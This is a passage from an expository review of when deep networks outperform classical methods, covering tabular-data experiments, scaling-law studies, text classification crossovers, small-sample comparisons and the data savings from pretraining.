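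Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, measured separately what a convolutional network gains from locality (small patches) and from weight sharing (the same weights for every patch). They considered the task of Li and colleagues too unlike real images, where an object such as a cat can appear anywhere against an irrelevant background. In their own task, an image has k patches of p values each. One patch, chosen at random, contains a fixed pattern or its negative, and the label indicates which. Everything else is noise. They compared three networks with one hidden layer, including a locally connected network, which has separate weights for each patch.

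| Network | Locality | Weight sharing | Examples needed | With 16 patches of 64 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | no | no | at least k²p | 16,384 |
| Locally connected | yes | no | between kp and k(k + p) | 1,024 to 1,280 |
| Convolutional | yes | yes | at most k + p | 80 |

The formulas leave out constants, logarithms and the noise level, so only the ratios in the last column mean much. The fully connected network must learn which inputs belong together, and then learn the pattern separately in each of the k positions. Locality removes most of the first task and weight sharing most of the second, and in this example each reduces the data needed by a factor of more than ten. Lahoti and colleagues allow only one pattern per image, so their task leaves out the combinations of parts that may make depth useful.

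### Experiments on altered tables

All these theorems concern invented tasks. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, looked for similar effects in 45 real tables on subjects such as house prices, bank marketing and taxi rides. They chose tables with at least roughly 3,000 rows and more than ten rows per column, and left out images, time series and very easy problems. They also removed missing values and cut the larger training sets to 10,000 rows.

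The comparison included random forests, two versions of gradient boosting, and four neural networks. Two networks were fully connected. One was plain, and the other was a ResNet, which adds shortcuts between layers (the image architecture of the same name is convolutional). The other two were transformers, which convert each column into its own vector before combining the vectors. Each method had about 400 random tuning runs per dataset.

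The trees were ahead at every tuning budget, and the gap stayed wide even after hundreds of runs. Most of the gap remained on tables that contained only numbers, although many people had blamed categorical columns, such as occupation or postcode, which networks can't use until someone converts them into numbers.

To find the cause of the gap between trees and networks, Grinsztajn and colleagues altered the tables and retrained the models. If an alteration changes the gap, the property it affects is probably part of the explanation. They did this only for classification tables with numerical columns. The 2022 version of the paper lists 15, with 5 to 54 columns each.

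One experiment smoothed the target by replacing each training label with a weighted average of the labels of similar rows, leaving the test labels unchanged. Even light smoothing clearly reduced the trees' accuracy but barely changed the networks'. The trees had evidently been using abrupt changes in the target, such as a jump in risk at a particular age, which the networks had not learned. A tree can represent a jump with a single split, whereas networks tend to learn gradual changes first.

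Another experiment tested the effect of useless columns. Removing the least important half of the columns hardly affected boosted trees, and trees trained only on the removed columns did poorly, so most of those columns contained little information. Removing them narrowed the gap between the ResNet, a fully connected network, and the other models, while adding columns of random numbers widened it. The transformer was affected much less than the ResNet, so useless columns are a problem for fully connected networks, not for deep learning in general.

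Finally, Grinsztajn and colleagues rotated the columns at random. This reversed the ranking, putting the networks ahead of the trees, and the ResNet overtook the transformer. The ResNet's accuracy stayed about the same while the other models got worse, so the trees' lead on the original tables depended on having meaningful columns to split on. When they removed the least important half of the columns before rotating, the other models lost less accuracy, which links this result to the one on useless columns.

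The theorems predict the direction of these effects but don't explain their size. For a table with 20 columns and 10,000 rows, with noise as large as the signal, the formula of Warmuth and colleagues guarantees a minimum penalty of only about 0.2% of the signal's variance. That minimum is for a very simple linear problem. A rotation-invariant learner's penalty may be much larger on real targets, but nobody has proved how much larger.

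### What "high-dimensional" has to mean

Adding useless columns to a table hurt networks relative to trees, contrary to a literal reading of the claim that deep learning is better on high-dimensional inputs. Extra inputs give a network an advantage only if their arrangement carries information that the network is built to use. The main kind of arrangement in a table is that each column has its own meaning, and trees are built to use that.

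This conclusion is firmer for ordinary tables than for very wide ones. Grinsztajn and colleagues excluded tables with many columns relative to rows, and the final version of their paper, *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?*, also sets a limit of 500 columns. A table of twenty thousand gene measurements for two hundred patients would not have qualified. The columns they added were pure noise, so the experiment does not show what happens when each new column contributes a little information.

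### Networks that treat each column separately

If the problem is that fully connected networks mix the columns from the start, one remedy is to process each column separately first. *On Embeddings for Numerical Features in Tabular Deep Learning* (Gorishniy, Rubachev and Babenko, 2022) does this by replacing each number with a vector, called an embedding. One method divides the range of a column into bins. With bins for ages 20–30, 30–40, 40–50 and 50–60, an age of 37 becomes (1, 0.7, 0, 0), because it is past the first bin and 70% of the way through the second. The network can then give each bin its own slope, so its response to age can bend sharply at 30 or 40. A small decision tree fitted to that column alone can choose the boundaries, which gives the network some of a tree's ability to find thresholds. Another method applies sine and cosine functions with trainable frequencies to the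 number, so that a small change in age can produce a large change in the network's input.

Simple networks with these embeddings performed about as well as transformers on eleven datasets of about 10,000 to 1.2 million rows each, most of them chosen because they suited boosted trees. The best networks that used the embeddings were competitive with boosted trees on some of the datasets.

Grinsztajn and colleagues noticed that very different embeddings all seemed to help, and suggested that much of the benefit comes simply from breaking rotation invariance. A result from Gorishniy and colleagues supports this. Their simplest embedding multiplies each number by a few trainable weights and adds constants. The next layer computes weighted sums anyway, so the embedding gives the network no new functions to represent, and any gain must come from how the network trains. The average score improved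 on nine of the eleven datasets, though several of the gains were tiny. On California house prices, the typical error fell by 4%, from 0.495 to 0.475. The embedding's weights, multiplied by those of the next layer, also resemble the products of weights that Warmuth and colleagues used.

RealMLP, a fully connected network, takes this approach further. Holzmüller, Grinsztajn and Steinwart (2024), in *Better by Default*, gave it wave-based embeddings for each numerical column and a layer that multiplies each input by its own trainable factor, so training can reduce the influence of useless columns. They chose its default settings on 118 datasets and tested it on 90 others and on the tables from the 2022 study. RealMLP was competitive with boosted trees on tables of 1,000 to 500,000 rows. It also includes many other changes, such as a new learning-rate schedule, so the result does not show how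 much of the improvement comes from correcting the three weaknesses.

### Later tests of the explanations

The smoothness explanation has had the most scrutiny. Dragoi, Gogianu and Burceanu (2026), in *Closing the gap on tabular data with Fourier and Implicit Categorical Features*, argue that some targets appear irregular because many numerical columns are really labels. In an eye-movement dataset, for example, one column is the number of the assignment a person was reading. Assignment 7 isn't "between" 6 and 8 in any useful sense, so a network that treats the number as a quantity has to learn a very jagged function. Dragoi and colleagues used statistical tests to find such columns, then converted them into categories. In other runs, they used wave-based features to help the network learn abrupt changes.

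They tested both remedies on 68 tasks from the benchmark of Grinsztajn and colleagues, with 150 tuning runs per model. On average, the best version of their network clearly beat XGBoost on classification and roughly matched it on regression. Wave-based features worked better on some tables, including one on forest cover, while converting columns into categories worked better on others, including the eye-movement data. The same conversion slightly lowered XGBoost's accuracy, as expected if trees already split such columns wherever a split is useful.

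However, the averages overstate how dependable the network was. On a few datasets, one lucky run found a good encoding and scored far above the others. When Dragoi and colleagues compared each model's top eight runs instead of its single best, XGBoost kept much of its lead on tables with categorical columns. Their results support the idea that networks lose accuracy on jagged targets, but someone still has to find the right encoding for each table.

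In *MultiTab* (2025), a benchmark that groups datasets by their properties, plain fully connected networks lost the most accuracy on tables with irregular targets, as expected. But XGBoost also had one of the largest drops, despite the reputation of trees for coping well with such targets. Networks that predict by comparing a new row with similar training rows lost less accuracy. These results suggest that irregular targets are hard for every method, and that trees have a smaller advantage on them than the 2022 results might imply. This is weaker evidence about causes than the smoothing experiment, which changes one property of the same table, because irregular tables may differ from regular ones in many other ways.

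Sensitivity to useless columns also seems to depend on the network. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) tested TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on synthetic tables, on data with two informative columns as the total number of columns rose from 4 to 512. In every reported test, the model gave the two informative columns the most attention, meaning the largest weights when it combines information across columns. The data was artificial, and large attention weights do not guarantee accurate predictions, but a fully connected network trained from scratch has no comparable mechanism for singling out columns.

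## Experiments that vary the amount of training data

The most direct test of the role of data is to train a model on larger and larger samples of one dataset and measure its error each time. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu did this with deep networks for German-to-English translation, language modelling (predicting the next word or character of a text), image classification and speech recognition. The experiments used roughly 50 years of GPU time.

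In each domain, they shuffled a large training set and took subsets spanning two to three orders of magnitude in size, each roughly twice as large as the one before. The ImageNet subsets ranged from 1 to 800 photographs per class. At each size, they searched for the network that did best on a fixed set of held-out examples, because a network that suits a thousand examples may be too small for a million.

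Over most of the range, the error showed no visible plateau and followed a power law, a/n^b, where n is the amount of training data. The exponent b was usually between 0.07 and 0.35. Halving the error therefore takes 2^(1/b) times as much data, which is about 7 times as much if b is 0.35 and about 20,000 times as much if b is 0.07.

| Task | Measure of error | b | Drop in error from doubling the data | Data needed to halve the error |
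|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | right label not among the top five guesses | 0.488 | 29% | 4 times |
| Images | prediction loss | 0.35 | 22% | 7 times |
| Images | top guess wrong | 0.309 | 19% | 9 times |
| Speech | wrong characters | 0.299 | 19% | 10 times |
| Translation | wrong words or word pieces | 0.128 | 8% | 225 times |
| Text, by character | prediction loss | 0.0936 | 6% | 1,600 times |
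| Text, by word | prediction loss | 0.0656 | 4% | 39,000 times |

The top-five figure for images falls outside the usual range, and the translation figure is a projection beyond the measured points. The last two rows are for language models, whose loss can never reach zero because text is partly unpredictable, so halving it may be impossible with any amount of data. Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019), in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, asked experts for more realistic targets, which were 1.4 to 3.9 times better than the best results of the time. According to the fitted curves, reaching them would take 33 times as much data for speech and 971 times as much for predicting text one character at a time.

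### Guessing, power law and plateau

Hestness and colleagues divide a learning curve into three regions. In the first, the network has very little data and does no better than guessing. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, this lasted until the training set had about 25 photographs per class, or 25,000 in total. Poor training settings can also keep a network at chance level when it has enough data, so this threshold depends partly on tuning.

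In the power-law region that follows, adding examples reduces the error. The error eventually levels off because some labels are wrong and some inputs do not contain enough information to determine the answer. Hestness and colleagues found this plateau on toy problems but in none of their real applications.

A network of fixed size can run out of capacity as the training data grows. A speech network with 1.7 million weights stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million stopped at around 860 hours. Deep networks keep improving with more data only if they also get larger, which requires more computation.

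Changing the architecture moved the curves up or down but hardly changed their slope. Two quite different kinds of word-prediction network had exponents within about 1% of each other. If two methods have the same b and no plateau, the ratio of their errors is the same at every n and their curves never cross. A deep network that starts behind a classical method can therefore overtake it only if the network's curve is steeper or its plateau is lower. Hestness and colleagues trained no classical models, so their curves show that networks keep improving, but not that classical methods would have stopped.

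The exponents also bear on the role of input dimension. Hestness and colleagues describe text as low-dimensional, speech as medium and images as high-dimensional. Images had the steepest curves and text the flattest, the reverse of what the curse of dimensionality would suggest if only dimension mattered. For photographs that vary in about 50 ways, assuming only that the function being learned has a limited slope would give an exponent b of about 0.04, while the measured value was 0.31. The comparison is rough because the theory and the experiments measure error differently, but it fits the view that image networks exploit some further structure.

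### Language models since 2022

Companies that build the largest language models rarely publish data of this kind, but OpenAI's chief scientist did in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on held-out code from the company's own software. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each token (a word or a piece of one) that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Hestness and colleagues used the same prediction loss for text.

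Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, which evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, leaving out an internal model that also appears on the chart. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability given to the right token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%. Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time, according to a curve that Kaplan (2026) published in reply in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

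Pretraining is clearly still producing gains, but these charts plot loss against the date, so they are not learning curves. Between one model and the next, a company may change the amount or quality of the data, the size of the network and the training method. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. Mowshowitz also mentions a change in how the models split text into tokens, which may distort the early part of the chart.

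In *gw's Shortform*, forum user gw (2026) offers one explanation for the sudden acceleration. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and made up for the delay with much more computation. gw presents this as a hypothesis for others to challenge. If it is right, more data may have contributed to the acceleration, but so did the accumulated research and the extra computation.

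Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate some of these causes. They took the best published recipe for building a language model from each year between 2019 and 2025, and the best public collection of text from each year, and trained small models on combinations of the two. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text helped as much as multiplying the training computation by 12, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe helped as much as multiplying it by 3.7. Patel and Han measured the benefit with ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

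"Data" here means better text as well as more of it. The 2019 collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collections draw on scrapes of the whole internet and use trained classifiers to select the most useful pages. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per weight, which comes to only about 6 billion tokens for a model of the size that Patel and Han could train. If they followed that rule, the 2019 collection was large enough, and most of the twelvefold gain came from quality. They expect quality to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text and would have to train on a heavily filtered collection many times over.

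### The 2015 crossover in text classification

None of these experiments compares deep learning with a classical method. *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Zhao and LeCun, 2015) makes that comparison on eight datasets of up to 3.6 million texts. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun built these datasets because most existing ones were too small for convolutional networks.

The classical models used logistic regression to predict each text's class from word or n-gram counts. One version counted the 50,000 most frequent words in the training set, and another counted the 500,000 most frequent n-grams, here sequences of up to five words. Some versions used TF-IDF, which gives less weight to words that occur in many documents. The networks took characters as input instead of words. The first 1,014 characters of each text, each encoded as one of 70 symbols, passed through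 six convolutional layers and three fully connected ones.

This gave the network about 71,000 input values and the classical model more, up to 500,000, so both had high-dimensional inputs. The main difference was that the network's inputs kept the characters in order, while the classical model's counts kept word order only within sequences of up to five words.

| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Error of best word-count model | Error of best character network |
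|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | topic | 120,000 | 7.64% | 9.51% |
| Sogou News | topic | 450,000 | 2.81% | 4.88% |
| DBpedia | topic | 560,000 | 1.31% | 1.55% |
| Yelp | good or bad review | 560,000 | 4.36% | 4.88% |
| Yelp | number of stars | 650,000 | 40.14% | 37.95% |
| Yahoo Answers | topic | 1,400,000 | 28.96% | 28.80% |
| Amazon | number of stars | 3,000,000 | 44.74% | 40.43% |
| Amazon | good or bad review | 3,600,000 | 7.98% | 4.93% |

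Zhang and colleagues concluded that methods based on word counts remain strong on datasets of up to several hundred thousand examples, and that character-level networks start to do better only at several million. Their table shows the word-count methods ahead on the four smallest datasets and the networks ahead on the four largest.

But the datasets also differ in other ways. The two Yelp datasets come from the same source, yet word counts did better on the one with 560,000 examples and the networks did better on the one with 650,000. That small difference in size is unlikely to have reversed the ranking, so the change of task probably did. Telling four stars from five may depend on how words combine, as in "good but not great", while single words are usually enough to identify a bad review. On Yahoo's topics, with 1.4 million examples, the networks led by only 0.16 percentage points, much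 less than their lead on Yelp's star ratings with about half the data. The vocabulary of a text often makes its topic obvious, which could explain why word counts did almost as well as the networks there.

Some evidence still suggests that the amount of training data matters. In classifying reviews as good or bad, n-grams were slightly ahead on Yelp, with 560,000 examples, while the network was far ahead on Amazon, with 3.6 million. But Amazon reviews are also less carefully written, and comparisons across datasets can't isolate the effect of size because the datasets differ in other ways too. For example, the best error was 7.64% on AG News with 120,000 examples and 28.80% on Yahoo with 1.4 million, which doesn't mean that more data made the models worse.

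Training both methods on samples of different sizes from the Amazon reviews would have been a better test. The task, the writers and the proportion of wrong labels would stay the same, so any change in which method did better would have to come from the number of training examples. Zhang and colleagues did not report this experiment.

### Stronger rivals on the same datasets

A year later, a simple model removed most of the networks' lead. *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (Joulin, Grave and colleagues, 2016) introduced fastText, which learns a short list of numbers for each word and each pair of adjacent words, averages the lists over the whole text and feeds the average to a linear classifier. It has no non-linear layers, and people choose the features, so it is much closer to the classical models than to a deep network.

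With word pairs, fastText had a lower error rate than the best character network of 2015 on seven of the eight datasets. The exception was the largest dataset, where fastText's error rate was 5.4% and the network's was 4.93%. On Amazon's star ratings, with 3 million examples, fastText's error rate was 39.8% and the network's was 40.43%. The crossover that Zhang and colleagues described was therefore largely specific to their own word-count models.

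Deep networks improved too. Conneau, Schwenk and colleagues (2016), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, built character networks with up to 29 convolutional layers and found that accuracy rose with depth. Figures that Joulin and colleagues give for both models allow a comparison with fastText:

| Training examples | Dataset | Error of fastText | Error of very deep network |
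|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 | AG News | 7.5% | 8.7% |
| 450,000 | Sogou News | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 560,000 | DBpedia | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 560,000 | Yelp, good or bad | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 650,000 | Yelp, stars | 36.1% | 35.3% |
| 1,400,000 | Yahoo Answers | 27.7% | 26.6% |
| 3,000,000 | Amazon, stars | 39.8% | 37.0% |
| 3,600,000 | Amazon, good or bad | 5.4% | 4.3% |

The earlier pattern reappears with smaller gaps. The deep network was behind on the smallest dataset, roughly level on the next three and ahead on the four largest. More data probably favours deep networks on text, but the dataset size at which they overtake classical models depends heavily on which models are compared. All of these networks were trained from scratch on the task's own texts.

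### Word counts against pretrained models

Pretraining changes the pattern. *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification* (Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves, 2025) compared three groups of methods on 22 datasets. The classical group, two linear models and a random forest, used TF-IDF word counts. The second group consisted of RoBERTa and three similar transformers, all pretrained on large amounts of general text. The third consisted of five much larger language models, such as Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Cunha and colleagues fine-tuned every model in the last two groups, which means they continued training it on the task's own examples. They scored all methods by macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that counts rare classes as heavily as common ones.

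A large language model had the best score on 21 of the 22 datasets. Cunha and colleagues report an average lead of about 7% over the classical methods. Comparing the best model from each group on each dataset gives a larger lead, about 11 points.

| Dataset | Texts | Best word-count model | RoBERTa | Best large language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (types of question) | 5,952 | 68.8 | 95.5 | 96.1 |
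| WOS-5736 (scientific topics) | 5,736 | 91.7 | 90.5 | 91.9 |
| SST1 (film reviews, five grades) | 11,855 | 34.8 | 53.8 | 59.3 |
| 20 Newsgroups (topics) | 18,846 | 89.8 | 86.8 | 90.4 |
| AG News (topics) | 127,600 | 91.8 | 94.2 | 95.7 |
| MEDLINE (medical topics) | 860,424 | 80.4 | 81.8 | 85.6 |

Word counts trailed the best language model by a median of 17 points on the eight small sentiment datasets, which have between 5,000 and 12,000 texts each, and by 5 points on MEDLINE, which has 860,000. If the amount of the task's own data decided which method did better, the gap should have been wider on MEDLINE.

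Small datasets are hard for word-count models because these models can't use words that are missing from the training texts. A pretrained model already represents "dreary" as similar to "dull". Most of the small sentiment datasets also consist of single sentences of about 20 words, so each example has few words to count. Documents in 20 Newsgroups and WOS-5736 are much longer and contain many subject-specific words, and on these datasets word-count models beat RoBERTa and nearly matched the largest models.

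Some of the language models' lead may be spurious, because these datasets are old and public and the pretraining data may have included some of the test texts. But such overlap would not easily explain why word counts do so well on 20 Newsgroups, which is just as old and public.

Making the pretrained model larger brought much smaller gains. The large language models beat the RoBERTa group by about 2% on average. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) similarly reports that on DBpedia, neither GPT-4o nor Claude beat the best fine-tuned transformer when prompted with instructions and a few examples. N-grams had already reached an error of 1.31% on that dataset in 2015. A more capable model has little left to improve when the categories are fixed and the vocabulary makes them easy to identify.

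### Speech recognition

In speech recognition, deep learning can need less training data than a classical method, contrary to the usual rule. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton et al., 2012) compares deep networks with Gaussian mixture models, the classical way of matching short stretches of audio to speech sounds. In one comparison, on telephone conversations, the classical system needed several times as many hours of recorded speech to match the network's error.

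This is the expected result when learning curves cross and n is past the crossover. On the invented curves used earlier, 10 + 100/√n for the classical method and 2 + 500/√n for the network, the classical method needs 100 examples to reach an error of 20%, and the network needs about 770. To reach 11%, the classical method needs 10,000 examples and the network only about 3,100. The classical method's error stays above 10% however many examples it has.

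Whether deep learning needs more data than classical machine learning therefore depends on the target accuracy. A network usually needs more examples to reach modest accuracy, but it may need fewer to reach high accuracy. The comparison at high accuracy is the relevant one for a product such as dictation, which is useless if it makes many errors.

### Small samples of images and sounds

Varying the number of training examples within one dataset lets researchers look for the point at which deep learning overtakes classical methods. Xu, Kinfu and colleagues (2021), in *When are Deep Networks really better than Decision Forests*, compared random forests with convolutional networks on small photographs from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using up to 10,000 training images. They set tasks with 3, 8 or 90 classes and repeated each task with 45 random choices of classes.

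Forests were more accurate on the smallest samples, but networks overtook them at around 100 images. When Xu and colleagues limited the networks to the time a forest takes to train, the crossover moved to around 1,000 images. Because changing only the time limit moved the crossover tenfold, such figures should not be treated as properties of the data. The forests' advantage on small samples also shrank as the number of classes grew.

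The largest network, ResNet-18, had an unfair advantage because it was pretrained and Xu and colleagues retrained only its last layer. It beat the forests throughout the 90-class task, but a five-layer network trained from scratch performed nearly as well, so the crossover does not depend on pretraining. The forests were also at a disadvantage because trees ignore the order of the pixels.

Arora, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks*, removed that handicap. Their classical method was the neural tangent kernel of a convolutional network, which shares the network's assumptions about how pixels fit together but cannot learn new features. They compared a 14-layer version with ResNet-34, a convolutional network trained from scratch, on samples of CIFAR-10:

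| Training images | Accuracy of kernel | Accuracy of ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.3% | 14.6% |
| 80 | 25.5% | 23.3% |
| 320 | 36.6% | 33.2% |
| 640 | 42.6% | 41.7% |
| 1,280 | 48.9% | 49.1% |

The kernel outperformed the network with up to 640 training images, and at 1,280 the difference was within the variation between runs. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that, on the full dataset of 50,000 training images, kernels of this kind were 6 to 8 percentage points behind the corresponding networks. This agrees with the lazy-training experiments in the Random Hierarchy Model, where fixed and learned features performed alike on small samples but diverged as the training set grew. Learning features seems to help only once there is enough data, even when both methods have the arrangement of the inputs built in.

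The crossover on CIFAR images was about 100 against a forest and 1,000 or more against a convolutional kernel. The two studies used different networks and numbers of classes, so the gap is only indicative. Still, a classical method with suitable assumptions about images seems to stay ahead of networks up to larger training sets than one without them.

Xu and colleagues also tested recordings of spoken digits, converted into small images showing the strength of each pitch over time. With 10 to 480 training recordings, forests were the most accurate at telling eight digits apart and about level with two of the networks at telling three apart. The pretrained ResNet-18 did far worse than the others. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small samples, but features learned from photographs may also transfer poorly to sound. The test sets contained only 90 or 240 recordings, and 480 training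 recordings may be too few for the networks to overtake the forests, so this result does not conflict with the one on telephone speech.

### Small tables

Tables give a different result over the same range of sample sizes. Xu and colleagues trained random forests and plain fully connected networks on 72 tables, using samples of up to 10,000 rows. The difference in accuracy depended little on sample size, and the forests tended to be ahead on the larger samples. Networks overtook forests on photographs with a hundred to a thousand examples, but 10,000 were not enough on typical tables. Because the same team ran both tests, this is fairly direct evidence that more data helps networks catch up only when the inputs are arranged in a way the networks can use. The comparison left out boosted trees and newer networks for tables, and the team tuned the settings on each full dataset, not on each sample.

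On very small tables, the choice of method often makes little difference. Arora and colleagues compared six classifiers on 90 small datasets from the public UCI repository. A kernel derived from infinitely wide, fully connected networks averaged 81.95% accuracy, random forests 81.56%, a standard Gaussian kernel 81.03%, and ordinary fully connected networks about 81%. *Random Features for the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2021) also ranks the network-derived kernel first on 90 small UCI datasets, ahead of random forests and several other classical methods. However, the kernel beat the forests on only 42 datasets and lost to them on 40.

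Differences on some individual tables were larger than these averages show. On the Balance Scale table, the kernel reached 98% accuracy and the forest 84.1%. The task is to predict which way a pair of scales will tip from the weight on each side and its distance from the centre. The answer depends on which side has the greater weight times distance, so a tree needs a staircase of splits, as it did on the rotated insurance table.

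## Experiments in which pretraining replaces a task's own data

A network that starts from random weights has to learn everything from the task's own examples. If the task is to sort film reviews into positive and negative, the network must use the same few thousand reviews to learn what words mean, how "not" changes a sentence and what reviewers tend to praise. Only the last is specific to the task. The network can learn the rest from other text during pretraining, which leaves much less to learn from the labelled reviews.

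### Three ways to use a pretrained network

Fine-tuning continues training the pretrained network on the new task. An engineer replaces the network's last layer, which scored the old classes, and trains some or all of the weights on the new examples. The weight updates are usually small, because large ones can erase what the network learned before.

An engineer can also leave the pretrained weights unchanged, run each example through the network once, and use the outputs of a late layer as fixed features for a simple classifier. This combines deep and classical methods, since the network has learned the features but a linear model or a random forest makes the prediction. It also leaves fewer weights to fit. The base version of the vision transformer, an image network described below, has 86 million weights and represents each picture with 768 numbers. A linear classifier that sorts those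 pictures into ten classes needs only 7,680 additional weights.

Fixed features let boosted trees use photographs. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a technical report from a company that builds models for tables, describes a benchmark of tables that include a column of images or free text. For models that cannot take such columns as input, a pretrained network converts each image or text into a long list of numbers. A standard statistical method then reduces the list to 30 numbers, which the model uses as ordinary columns.

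In-context learning puts the labelled examples into the network's input, next to the new case, and the network predicts the answer without any change to its weights. Large language models do this when a prompt contains a few solved examples. The examples must all fit in the input at once. *A systematic evaluation of in-context learning in large language models*, a study of antibody sequences, compares this approach with a random forest, a small network and TabPFN, each given fixed features from protein models. TabPFN also takes its training data as context, and the study left it out of one task because the 813,878 training examples were far more than it was designed for.

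### Action recognition on UCF-101

UCF-101 contains 13,320 short video clips of 101 actions, such as brushing teeth, playing the flute and doing push-ups. But the clips come from only about 2,500 different videos, or roughly 25 per action, according to *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* (2017).

*Large-scale Video Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (Karpathy, Toderici and colleagues, 2014) compared hand-designed features with a convolutional network on these clips. The hand-designed features recorded edges, textures, colours and local movements. Counting how often each kind occurred gave 25,000 numbers per video. A small neural network classified these counts, because it did better than a linear model. The convolutional network worked on the pixels of ten frames at a time. Karpathy and colleagues trained it both from scratch and after pretraining on Sports-1M, their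 collection of a million YouTube videos of 487 sports.

| Method | Accuracy on UCF-101 |
|---|---|
| Hand-designed features | 59.0% |
| Convolutional network from scratch | 41.3% |
| Pretrained, new last layer on fixed features | 64.1% |
| Pretrained, top three layers retrained | 65.4% |
| Pretrained, all layers retrained | 62.2% |

On the small video collection, the network trained from scratch scored almost 18 points below the hand-designed features. On Sports-1M, which has a million videos, the same design trained from scratch scored 60.9%, compared with 55.3% for the hand-designed features. The two tasks differ in more than size, but crossing learning curves would produce this kind of reversal. With pretraining, the network also beat the hand-designed features on the small collection. Retraining every layer reduced the gain, probably because the network overfitted the few clips available.

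Stronger hand-designed features than these existed at the time. The best motion features, which followed points as they moved through a video, reached 87.9% accuracy. Pretrained networks narrowly passed that the following year with 88.6%, using a separate calculation of how each part of the picture moves as an extra input. Without it, they reached 82.6%.

The Kinetics collection addressed the shortage of video data with 306,245 clips, each from a different video, and at least 400 clips per action. Networks pretrained on Kinetics achieved significant further gains on the older, smaller collections.

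### How much pretraining data a vision transformer needs

The amount of pretraining data a network needs depends on how many assumptions about the data are built into its design. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) tested this with the vision transformer, which cuts a picture into square patches and processes them as a language model processes words. A 224 by 224 picture gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The vision transformer has very few of a convolutional network's built-in assumptions about images, and at the start of training it has no information about which patches are next to each other.

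Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained transformers and convolutional networks of the ResNet family on three collections of labelled photographs, then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. The transformers performed worse than the ResNets after pretraining on ImageNet itself, which has 1.3 million photographs, but better after pretraining on JFT, a Google collection of 303 million. Because the collections also differ in content, the team ran a second experiment using only JFT, pretraining on random subsets of 9, 30 and 90 million photographs and on the full set. They tested each network by keeping its features fixed and fitting a linear classifier to a small number of ImageNet photographs.

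With 9 million photographs, a small transformer did much worse than a ResNet of similar speed, but with 90 million or more it did better. A larger pair of networks showed the same reversal. The crossover point might have been lower with better tuning, since the team used the same settings for every subset and added no extra protection against overfitting on the small ones.

Both models here are deep networks, but the way one overtakes the other resembles the crossovers between classical and deep methods. The transformer learned some of what a convolutional network has built in. After training, its internal codes were similar for neighbouring patches and related for patches in the same row or column.

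The new tasks needed few examples. On a set of 19 tasks with 1,000 training images each, a large transformer averaged 72.7% after pretraining on 14 million photographs and 76.3% after pretraining on JFT, with the same task data in both cases. JFT pretraining also took about three times the computation and used different photographs, so not all of the gain can be attributed to the amount of pretraining data.

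All of this pretraining used millions of labels. In an early attempt to pretrain without labels, Dosovitskiy and colleagues hid patches of each picture and trained a smaller transformer to fill them in. The model then reached 79.9% accuracy on ImageNet, 2 points better than training from scratch but 4 points worse than pretraining with labels.

### What 100 labelled reviews are worth

For text, Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, measured the benefit of pretraining in labels saved. Their method has three stages:

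1. Train a network to predict the next word on 28,595 Wikipedia articles, about 103 million words in total.
2. Continue the same training on texts from the task, such as film reviews. This stage needs no labels.
3. Add a classifier and train it on the labelled texts. Only the last layer changes at first, and each further pass through the data frees one more layer. Lower layers also move in smaller steps, each 2.6 times smaller than those of the layer above.

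With 100 labelled film reviews, the network pretrained on Wikipedia matched one trained from scratch on 1,000. When the second stage of training could also use 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it matched one trained from scratch on 10,000. Howard and Ruder's abstract gives only this hundredfold figure, which slightly overstates the benefit of pretraining on Wikipedia because the result also required 50,000 texts from the task itself.

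The invented learning curves used earlier, 10 + 100/√n for the classical method and 2 + 500/√n for the network, cross at 2,500 examples. If pretraining makes each label worth ten, n becomes 10n in the network's formula, so 500 falls to about 158 and the crossover falls to about 53 examples. If it makes each label worth a hundred, 500 falls to 50 and the network is ahead from the first example. A real saving may vary with n, and Howard and Ruder's factors are for 100 labels.

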